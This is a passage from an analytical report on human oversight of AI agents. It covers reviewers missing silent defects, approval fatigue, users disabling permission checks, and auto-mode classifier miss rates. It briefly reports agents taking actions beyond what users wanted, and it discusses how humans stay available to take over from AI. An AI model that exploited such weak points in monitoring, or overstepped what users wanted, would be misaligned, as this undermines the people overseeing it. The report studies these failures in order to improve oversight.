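They also did not know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking whether they were sure.

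Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they caught. Time was a clearer sign. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, and they spent more of that time not typing when they caught it. Some of the extra time must have gone to making the repair. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably show whether someone had caught a defect.

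Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. However, the participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company cannot assume that its heaviest users of agents are its best checkers.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they were better at recognising what they found. The feedback may have caused this, but every participant received it, so practice from the first three tasks could also have caused it. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", a reason for suspicion that people don't have in ordinary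 office work.

The study also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This might mean that a single success can undo the effect of a warning, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

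The tasks also varied in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest and 8% in the hardest, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, probably more than in most real work, which should have made participants more alert. But no customer stood to lose anything, and one participant admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

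### Approval habits

Developers at work report similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers put a lot of effort into setting limits and planning with the agent beforehand, but they rarely watched it work. Afterwards, instead of reading the code carefully, many skimmed the changes, took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some simply trusted the agent on unfamiliar work, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and the developers mostly delegated small tasks, for which a quick look may have been enough.

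Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about approving an agent's requests to run commands or read files, actions whose effects may never appear in the finished code. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 61% among those who reviewed code carefully and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the invoice case, a developer might read every changed line of code and still approve the command that converts the database without examining it closely.

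Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were no more careful with them. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Despite this adjustment, heavy involvement with agents could still lead people both to hear about incidents and to approve actions without close review. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

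Makers of coding tools have records of actual approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Those approval rates alone are weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Anthropic also ran a more informative test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

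Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. That could explain a low catch rate, but it less easily explains why the rate fell during a session, because the stakes stayed the same. Part of the fall may still have occurred because testers who clicked quickly got through more requests and so accounted for more of the later ones.

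Frequent approval requests encourage people to say yes without reading carefully, because "yes" is almost always the right answer. Saying yes lets the work continue, while careful reading helps only in the rare case when something is wrong. Alarms can create the same problem. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore an automated warning system, a "cry-wolf" effect, and false alarms are harder to avoid when real hazards are rare.

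Users also bypass approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### When checking less is rational

Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint (2000) that the label serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone watching several things has to look away from each of them some of the time. Even if she divides her attention perfectly, a few failures will happen while she is looking elsewhere, so a missed failure doesn't prove that she was checking too little.

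Dhanorkar and colleagues also defend the developers they studied, describing their shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than anyone can read. Usage records cited by Wu, Wermke and colleagues show that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. That looks more like a change of method than a loss of interest. Instead of approving each step, they monitor the agent and focus on moments when something seems off.

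The formula *p·s·L* > *k* partly supports this. If an agent really does fail on 1% of tasks, the developer in the earlier example should stop paying $10 to read each change. Calling her complacent requires evidence that she checks less than the error rate and stakes justify.

One sign that a person is not weighing the costs and benefits of checking would be that her checking does not depend on the error rate. In the 1992 report, people whose automation missed seven faults per block were no better at catching them than people whose automation missed two. If they had been weighing costs and benefits, they should have watched the worse system more closely. The reduced monitoring also did not seem to help them on the joystick task, where the report found no significant differences in performance. But with only 24 people divided among four conditions, the study could have missed a real difference.

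Another sign would be that she checks no more carefully when the stakes are higher. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues gives mixed evidence on this. Developers were least likely to skip close review when approving requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21% often skipped it) and most likely to skip it for access to the internet and outside tools (36%), which makes sense. Yet developers of safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

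Most participants who missed a silent defect in the Python experiment were confident that there was none, even though they had been told that the supplied checks were incomplete. A person who sensibly skips a check should know that the work is unchecked, so this confidence suggests that sensible skipping does not explain most of these misses.

The last difference is whether she would find out if the agent got worse. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that busy operators may stop tracking how well a system performs and rely on their earlier judgement. That saves effort while the system stays the same, but a company may change the model behind its agent several times a year. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* (2026) proposes measuring the problem by how far reliability has to fall before half of the people monitoring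 the system report a failure.

A developer can protect herself by fully checking a random sample of changes. If she checks one in 20, she will catch few errors directly, but she will keep learning about the error rate. Thirty-four successes were enough to bring her best guess below 2.9%, but to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 2.9%, she would need more than 100 correct results in a row, even if her checks never missed an error. At one change in 20, that would take over 2,000 changes. A rational developer would therefore reduce her checking much more slowly than most people probably do, and she would return to full checking when the model changed.

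### Making failures visible

The most direct remedy is to make silent failures visible. Participants in the Python experiment readily identified faulty code when a failed check pointed to it. A shop could compare every refund its bot reports with the payment company's records and flag any mismatch. The customer in the coat case would then not have had to discover the missing $60 herself.

People who rely on an alarm can still miss failures, because the alarm can also fail silently. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software. Several of its monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that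 returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if 10 of 100 checks had crashed and the other 90 had passed. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly flagged long-running work as a failure and repeatedly triggered "repairs" that disrupted the service.

The operator responded by recreating failures and confirming that the right check failed. She also came to want evidence that each check had run. A company can do both with little effort, although a recreated failure only tests for a problem that somebody has already thought of.

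### Planted errors

People are bad at finding things that are rarely there. In a laboratory search task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Partly for this reason, airports test screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine. A company can test the people who check its AI's work in the same way.

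Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in 125 newly trained American airport screeners who searched simulated bags. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. After a block with many threats, in which they also received feedback, they detected rare threats better than they had at the start. They improved partly because they were more willing to call something a threat, which also produces more false alarms. The experiment was part of the screeners' final evaluation, so it does not show how long the improvement lasts on the job.

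For a support team, planted errors could be false entries in a copy of the refund log. If a supervisor reviews 1,000 refunds a week and one is wrong, 20 planted errors would raise the share of wrong refunds from 0.1% to about 2%. The company could also use planted errors to estimate *d*, the chance that someone notices a failure, which it otherwise cannot know because it has no count of unnoticed failures. Estimating *d* to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 planted errors.

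Planted errors have to vary. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) warns that people who repeatedly see the same few staged failures may become practised at handling just those. A supervisor might become excellent at spotting swapped digits and still miss a refund to the wrong customer. Planted errors also take up time, and someone has to make sure they are all removed before they affect customers, for example through a bug that changes their invoices.

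The 1-in-11 result is weak evidence that a single success can undo the effect of a failure. If it can, planting occasional errors would do little to keep people alert from one planted error to the next. Planted errors would still be useful for measuring how often people catch them.

### Required reasoning before approval

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the AI's work. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. In one, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's. The designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and staff may look for ways around them.

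The Python experiment suggests asking reviewers a specific question, such as "which requirement do the tests not cover, and what happened when you tried it?", rather than giving them a box labelled "I have reviewed this change". People could easily have ticked the box for the 23 tasks on which they made only generic checks, but bluffing an answer to the question would have been harder. One participant did this kind of check without being asked, noticing that the supplied example never tested whether capital letters mattered, trying it, and finding the defect. The question addresses the step at which most of the failed attempts stopped. Asking it would not help someone who lacks the skill to interpret the result, and the study did not test this approach.

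Giving people something concrete to inspect may also help. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. These developers may just be more careful in general, although the survey's broader measure of careful code review was not linked to fewer such approvals.

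### Fewer but weightier requests

If an agent demanded written reasons fifty times a day, people would soon write boilerplate. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, which suggests that people pay more attention to decisions that matter. Plans also leave more room for differences of taste, so attention does not explain the whole gap.

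Anthropic's auto mode uses a separate AI model to check risky actions that a user would otherwise have to approve. The model blocks those that seem dangerous, and Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve risky actions again. In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

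Auto mode did less well on harder cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Often it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be worse than manual review for someone who reads every request carefully.

A filter could help people stop more dangerous actions by sending them fewer harmless ones to review. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. If it asks for approval of every action and people catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, they stop about 14. Now suppose a filter passes on 90% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. People then see about 490 requests, of which 90, or nearly one in five, are dangerous. They stop more than 14 if they catch at least 16%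 of those 90, which should be easier when a request is no longer almost certain to be harmless.

No one is shown the ten dangerous actions that the filter misses. If one of them could wreck the invoice database, the developer needs a fixed rule that requires the AI to always ask before touching it. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

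## Whether a person is available when needed

A support worker who is busy with another customer cannot take over a failed refund, even if someone noticed the failure quickly. The second link in the chain, *a*, is the chance that a person is free in time. A company can estimate *a* by treating its reserve of people as a queue.

The arrival rate is the number of contacts per hour that need a person, and the handling time is how long a person spends on each. Multiplying them gives the load, *A*, which is the average number of people the work keeps busy. If *N* people are on duty, their utilisation, the share of their time they spend on customers, is *A*/*N*.

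Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large shop gets 1,000 contacts an hour. Its AI resolves 800, and the other 200 go to people, who need 10 minutes for each. The load is 200 × 1/6, or 33.3 hours of work every hour, which would fully occupy 33.3 people. The shop has 38 people on duty, so their utilisation is 88%.

### Why waits rise steeply

Customers may have to wait even when 38 people can handle 228 contacts an hour and only 200 arrive, because the contacts arrive unevenly. A line forms during a busy ten minutes, and staff cannot use their earlier idle time to clear it. The less spare capacity they have, the longer the line takes to clear, and the more likely it is that another rush starts first.

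The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the mathematics for telephone exchanges in the early 20th century. His Erlang C formula gives the chance that a customer has to wait:

**P(wait) = X / (S + X)**

Here X = (A<sup>N</sup>/N!) × N/(N − A), and S is the sum of A<sup>k</sup>/k! for every k from 0 to N − 1. The average wait, counting customers who don't wait at all, is P(wait) × *h*/(*N* − *A*), where *h* is now the handling time. Because the spare staff, *N* − *A*, are in the denominator, the wait grows without limit as they shrink to zero. For the invented shop, the formula gives:

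| People on duty | Utilisation | Chance of any wait | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 83% | 19% | 17 seconds | 1% |
| 38 | 88% | 33% | 43 seconds | 3% |
| 36 | 93% | 55% | 2 minutes | 15% |
| 35 | 95% | 70% | 4 minutes | 30% |
| 34 | 98% | 87% | 13 minutes | 62% |
| 33 | over 100% | 100% | keeps growing | 100% |

Losing four of the 38 people makes the average wait 18 times as long. If customers give up after five minutes, *a* falls from about 97% to roughly 40%.

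The formula assumes that customers arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that any worker can take any case. It also assumes that nobody hangs up. In practice some customers do, which shortens the line for everyone else, so the formula overestimates waits when staff are busy almost all the time.

A small drop in the share of contacts the AI resolves has the same effect as losing staff. If it resolves 78% instead of 80%, support staff get 220 contacts an hour instead of 200, and the average wait rises from 43 seconds to almost six minutes. At 77%, they get 230 and can never catch up. A manager who sees the AI's success rate fall by three percentage points may not realise that their staff's workload has risen by 15%.

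Handling time can also rise if the AI takes over more of the easy cases, because the cases left for people are harder. A team of 38 people can keep up with 200 contacts an hour only while the average case takes less than 11.4 minutes.

### When the AI fails for everyone at once

The shop keeps enough staff in reserve to cover an AI that fails one customer in five. If the AI goes down completely for three hours, all 1,000 contacts an hour go to the 38 people, who can handle 228 an hour, so the line grows by 772 an hour. When the AI comes back, 2,316 customers are waiting. If staff take them in order, the last one will wait about ten hours.

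The line then shrinks slowly because staff still receive their usual 200 contacts an hour and can handle only 28 more. Clearing the 2,316 waiting contacts at that rate takes about 83 hours with 38 people on duty day and night. If the AI can resolve its usual 80% of the waiting contacts, staff can clear the remaining 463 or so in about 17 hours.

This arithmetic assumes that nobody gives up or makes contact twice. The line would shorten if customers gave up, although their problems would remain unsolved, and lengthen if they made contact again. If just over 1% of the 2,316 made contact again each hour, and each of those contacts took a person another ten minutes, those contacts would fill the 28 spare places and the line would not shrink.

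To keep pace during the outage, the shop would need at least 167 people. Few companies would pay 129 extra people to wait for a rare event. A reserve sized for ordinary failures is therefore far too small for an outage, so the shop needs a separate plan. It could collect refund requests through a simple web form that doesn't use AI, and tell customers when to expect an answer. Staff could start with the cases where delay does the most harm. The plan should also account for any AI tools the support staff use, since those may stop working at the same time.

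*Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026, according to the tracking company Downdetector. Walker noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The providers' notices broadly confirm the report. OpenAI's status page acknowledged problems with ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down* (2026). According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Anthropic reported elevated errors (more failed requests than usual, but not a complete shutdown) for several Claude models from about 13:23 UTC. xAI reported outages from 13:30, which also affected the interface that other companies use to build Grok into their products.

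Many companies keep a second AI provider as a backup. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching helps little when several services fail together. Two providers that are each down 1% of the time would both be down for about one hour a year if their failures were independent, but for 88 hours if they always failed together. CircleID found no evidence that the September outages had a common cause, so they may have been a coincidence. Even if outages are unrelated, a provider that is still running could become overloaded if other providers' customers all switch to it at once.

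### Staffing cuts and reversals

Companies that expect AI to do the work have a reason to keep fewer people in reserve. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer-service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% said their organisations had cut support staff because of AI, and the average cut among those organisations was 16.7% over 18 months. A cut of that size in the invented shop would leave 32 people for work that needs at least 34.

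A reserve can also shrink without job cuts. In the same survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, and 39% were moving support staff to other parts of the business. If one of the shop's 38 people left each month and nobody replaced them, the staff would have no single decision to object to. The average wait would still be only about two minutes after two months, but in the fifth month the line would start growing without limit.

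In Gartner's survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If all of the 7% had cut staff because of AI, a third of the companies that made such cuts have already rehired. Gartner's analysts criticize companies for cutting staff based on what they expect AI to do rather than what it has done. They predict that half of the companies that cut support staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Rehiring does not immediately restore the reserve of people who can take over from AI, because new staff need training and some of the former staff's knowledge is lost.

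In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August, the bank apologised and reversed the decision. It said that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

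The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts about cutting 45 jobs. At 10 minutes per call, that is about 333 hours of work a week, or roughly nine full-time jobs. The bank's calls may take longer, but they would have to average about 50 minutes to account for all 45. The bank may have had other reasons for the cut, such as expecting the bot to improve.

In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible schedules so that customers could always choose to talk to a person. It kept using the assistant, although news outlets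 called the change a retreat from AI. By November 2025, Klarna was saying that the assistant did the work of 853 agents.

Flexible workers make a good reserve because a company can call in more of them when the queue grows. They would help with a Monday-morning rush, but an outage like the one in the example would require more than four times the usual staff within minutes, and the company would need to have trained them all in advance.

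Customers want a person to be available even when they like the AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that 50% thought generative AI made customer service easier, while 87% called it essential that companies using it offer a way to reach a person. Customers unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds. The 87% figure doesn't show how many people a company needs on duty, because customers who want the option may not use it.

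### The right to reach a person

Lawmakers have started to turn this demand into rules. The rules differ in whom they cover and, more importantly for queues, in whether they limit waiting times.

New York City proposed the most detailed of these rules on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that it would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service system relies on technology for all or "substantially all" of the communication. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that the rule would cover old-fashioned phone menus too, and that companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person.

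*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that, under the draft rule, a company offering no way to reach a person would be presumed to be in violation but could try to prove otherwise. An acceptable route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in line and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the line is unreasonably long, the company can offer an alternative, such as its opening hours, an email address, or a callback with a stated timeframe. The draft is therefore softer than the summary in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026), which described the rule as requiring a quick connection to a person when a chatbot cannot help.

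The shop with 2,316 customers waiting could therefore comply by taking messages. This is sensible, because no rule can make 129 trained people available during an outage, but it means the rule guarantees customers only a place in line or a substitute for one, not a person to help them.

According to Brinsa, the draft would also require companies to compile figures at least once a year on how many automated contacts were resolved without a transfer, and how many came from customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. Many companies judge a bot by its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. A customer who gives up improves that rate as much as one whose problem is solved. The figure for repeat contacts would reveal some of the failures that had been counted as resolved, but not the customers who gave up for good.

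Fines would range from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third or later one, and violators would also have to repay the people harmed. The rule is not yet in force. The city scheduled a hearing for 19 November, and Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026) gives 18 December as the end of the comment period. Companies would then get time to adapt.

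California has gone further. From 1 January 2027, companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request or schedule a conversation within one business day, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. However, Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) describes the duty as a "good-faith effort", which gives companies some leeway when things go wrong. They will need it because, in the outage example, the wait for a person passes 15 minutes after less than five minutes of downtime.

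Spain's Law 10/2025, which parliament passed in December 2025, sets a stricter standard for ordinary days. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. Customers who reach an automated system can ask for a person, and companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes, on average. Companies have 12 months to adapt, until late December 2026. By the Erlang C formula, the invented shop would answer about 92% of calls within three minutes with 38 people, just missing the standard, and would narrowly meet it with 39. Meeting this fairly demanding standard on an ordinary day may therefore require only one extra worker.

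The EU's Directive 2023/2673 is much narrower. It covers financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan or an insurance policy bought online, so it would not help the customer with the coat. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, the customer has a right to human intervention on request before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The person must use the same language as the seller's pre-contract information. Member states had to apply these rules through their own laws from 19 June 2026. The directive sets no maximum wait.

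None of these limits on waiting ensures that the person who answers can fix the problem. Brinsa warns that a company could connect customers to someone who has no power to reverse a charge. Waiting times would look good even though *c*, the chance of a repair, was close to zero.

### The same bottleneck in code review

Software teams have a similar queue. Developers and coding agents usually submit changes as pull requests, which wait for review before they join the main code. Agents can open pull requests much faster than people can read them.

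Suppose a team of five can review 20 pull requests a day and used to write 15. With agents, they open 24. The backlog grows by four a day, so after 20 working days, 80 pull requests are waiting. Even if the agents' code is good, the team would still deliver only 20 changes a day, and some of the waiting ones would go out of date as other people changed the same files.

Data from companies that sell software for measuring developers' work are consistent with this. In Faros AI's July 2025 analysis of more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their reviews took 91% longer. The comparison cannot show that AI caused the delay, since heavy users may differ in other ways. In LinearB's 2026 benchmarks, which cover more than eight million pull requests, those written by AI waited more than four times as long for a review to start. About a third of them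 were eventually accepted, compared with more than 80% of those that people wrote by hand.

The low acceptance rate makes the bottleneck worse than it looks from the number of pull requests. If a third of them are accepted, reviewers have to look at three to get one useful change. The low rate also gives reviewers a reason to leave the AI's work until last, which could explain much of the wait.

With a coding agent, one person can now submit more work than reviewers can keep up with. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), a study of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents, describes a developer who submitted about as many in three days with an agent as in the previous three years. Open-source reviewers are often volunteers, so projects can't schedule more of them. In January 2026, the drawing-tool project tldraw announced that it would automatically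 close pull requests from outside contributors. The next month GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, added a setting that lets projects turn off pull requests or limit them to approved collaborators.

Those projects reduced the arrival rate, which a support desk can hardly do because it doesn't control when customers have problems. A software team can stop its agents from opening new pull requests while ten are waiting, and it loses little by doing so because unreviewed code is not yet of use to anyone. A software team also has more time, since a new feature can usually wait. Urgent repairs, such as a fix for an invoice program that is charging the wrong tax, need a way to skip the queue.

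Reviewers can also clear a backlog by reading less carefully. This is the most tempting option and the hardest to detect, because the queue gets shorter and the merged changes look like progress. In the chain, the team raises *a* by lowering *d*, the chance that someone notices a failure. A customer may write back within days of a rushed support reply, whereas a silent failure missed in a rushed review may not come to the reviewer's attention for months.

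Another option is to let AI do part of the reviewing. When Anthropic launched a code-review tool in March 2026, it said its engineers' code output had grown by 200% in a year and review had become a bottleneck. The share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the tool. Anthropic was promoting a product, and more comments do not necessarily mean more errors were caught. The tool may well reduce the time people spend on each change. But a team that relies on it to keep the queue short has the same problem as the shop, because an outage at the provider would leave its reviewers with more work than they have time to do.

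## What the person must be told

Once a person is free, she still has to find out what the AI has already done (link *i* in the chain). A staffing plan may leave out the time this takes, and two extra minutes per case would overwhelm the shop's 38 support workers.

### What a chat or a changed file leaves out

A support worker who takes over can usually read the chat, and a developer can open the files that the agent changed, but neither the chat nor the files show what the AI was trying to do. For example, if three invoice files are still in dollars, the developer cannot tell from the code whether the agent left them that way on purpose or had not reached them yet.

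Failed attempts can leave no trace. If an agent tries a fix that fails and then reverses it, the files look as they did before, so the developer may spend an hour on the same idea. In the coat case, the payment system's log records the failed gift card refunds and the $120 that did go through, but a support worker who reads only the chat might miss both.

Untested assumptions are the hardest to spot because they look like facts. Suppose the agent searched for files that read the invoice database, found seven and assumed there were no others. If the accountant's monthly report also reads the database, the developer couldn't tell from the changed code that the agent had missed it.

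### Two handoff notes

A handoff note is a written record that goes with the task and fills these gaps. For the two opening cases, with a few more invented details, the notes could look like this:

| | Coat refund | Sales tax bug |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund $180 for a returned coat | Fix the rounding of sales tax on invoices |
| Done | Approved the return; refunded $120 to the credit card | Converted the invoice database from dollars to cents; changed four of the seven files that read it |
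| Tried without success | Refunding $60 to the gift card, three times; error each time: card expired | Passing the invoice-total test; expected $107.25, got $10,725.00 |
| State now | Customer has $120 and is owed $60 | Billing, export and reminder files still read cents as dollars |
| Not checked | Whether the shop can issue a replacement gift card | Whether any other program reads the database |
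| Promises and permissions | Told the customer she would get the full $180 | Nobody approved the database conversion |
| Way back | None needed | Copy of the database from before the conversion |
| Suggested next step | Send the $60 in another form | Convert the other three files and rerun the test |

Each note takes less than a minute to read. The lines that prevent the worst mistakes cover what has not happened: the $60 never arrived, three files were not converted and nobody gave approval.

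### How much a record saves

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much a record of earlier work helps whoever continues it. The study used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. An AI model, Qwen3.6-27B, started each task. The researchers interrupted it after its first change to the code, after its first test result and, if a test failed, after its next change. This produced 181 interruption points.

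At each point they froze the files and had a second model, the successor, finish the job. It received the original task and one of four handoffs:

- the files alone
- the files and the raw log of everything the first model had done
- the files and a free-form summary
- the files and a structured note with fixed fields

Three successors (Qwen again, Gemma and Devstral) each took over at all 181 points, once with each of the four handoffs, for a total of 2,172 takeovers. The table shows the median number of steps, counting each action and each result as one step, and the share of tasks solved.

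| Handoff | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 steps, 46.4% solved | 49 steps, 42.5% solved | 175 steps, 34.3% solved |
| Raw log | 41 steps, 52.5% solved | 21 steps, 49.2% solved | 73 steps, 49.2% solved |
| Summary | 53 steps, 51.4% solved | 33 steps, 44.2% solved | 123 steps, 43.6% solved |
| Structured note | 55 steps, 50.8% solved | 39 steps, 43.6% solved | 125 steps, 44.8% solved |

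Compared with the files alone, each kind of record cut the median number of steps by 20–59% and the prompt tokens (the total text the successor had to process) by 42–63%. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes.

Gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The raw log helped all three successors. The summary and the structured note clearly helped only Devstral, and the improvements for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance.

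The solved rates also include easy cases. At 61 of the 181 points, the first model had already fixed the problem, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix. Devstral lost 14 of those 61 fixes with the files alone, but only one with a summary. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with a summary. A line such as "this part is finished and its tests pass" may therefore be as useful as a list of the remaining work.

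At the 110 points where the work still needed finishing, successors with only the files solved between 13.6% and 23.6% of tasks, depending on the model. With the best kind of record for each model, they solved between 23.6% and 28.2%, which left more than 70% unsolved even in the best case. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none. A good record raises *i*, but finishing the task also depends on *c*, the successor's ability to make the repair.

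The interruptions most like a real fallback came after a failed test. There were only 31 of these, but successors with just the files needed the most steps in these cases, and the raw log raised the share solved by 6.5 to 19.4 percentage points. Unlike the files, the log shows which test failed and how the first model responded.

### Log, summary or structured note

The raw log did best overall, but its length would be a problem for people. With the log, the successor's opening prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of note and 7,200 with the files alone. The log therefore adds roughly 13,000 words, which would take a person most of an hour to read. The notes add about 450 words, or two minutes' reading.

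Neither the structured note nor the summary was consistently better. In one task, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and what was still uncertain about the partial fix. In another, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using it failed while those with the log or the summary succeeded. In a third, only the successor with the raw log succeeded. A person taking over should probably get a short structured note with room for free text and a link to the full log.

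All the successors were AI models, so these results only suggest what would help people. A developer who knows the project well may need less explanation than a model that has never seen it, and she can't skim thousands of words in seconds. The researchers also interrupted the first model at set points, whether or not its work was going well. People usually take over because the AI has failed, so their tasks are likely to be harder.

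### When the record gets in the way

A full record can hold back a more capable successor. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had a cheap model start a coding task and a stronger one from the same family finish it, and then tried the reverse. They ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a pair of Claude models and a pair of GPT models, varying when the switch happened and what record the second model received. The successor always kept the changed files. When the stronger model took over, the shares of tasks solved were:

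| | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Strong model takes over with the full log | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong model takes over with the cheap model's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Strong model takes over with the files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Strong model alone from the start | 79.2% | 83.7% |

The stronger models did best when they started from scratch. When they continued the cheaper model's work instead, they did best with no record of what it had done. In the Claude pair, starting again also cost less, at $0.90 per task including the abandoned work, compared with $1.61 for continuing with the full log. In the GPT pair, continuing cost less ($0.36 against $0.51), but the stronger model solved fewer tasks.

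Even without the log, the stronger models did worse than from a clean start. The half-finished changes themselves may have misled them. A developer who takes over the invoice program should therefore consider restoring the old version, if that is still possible, before trying to complete the agent's plan.

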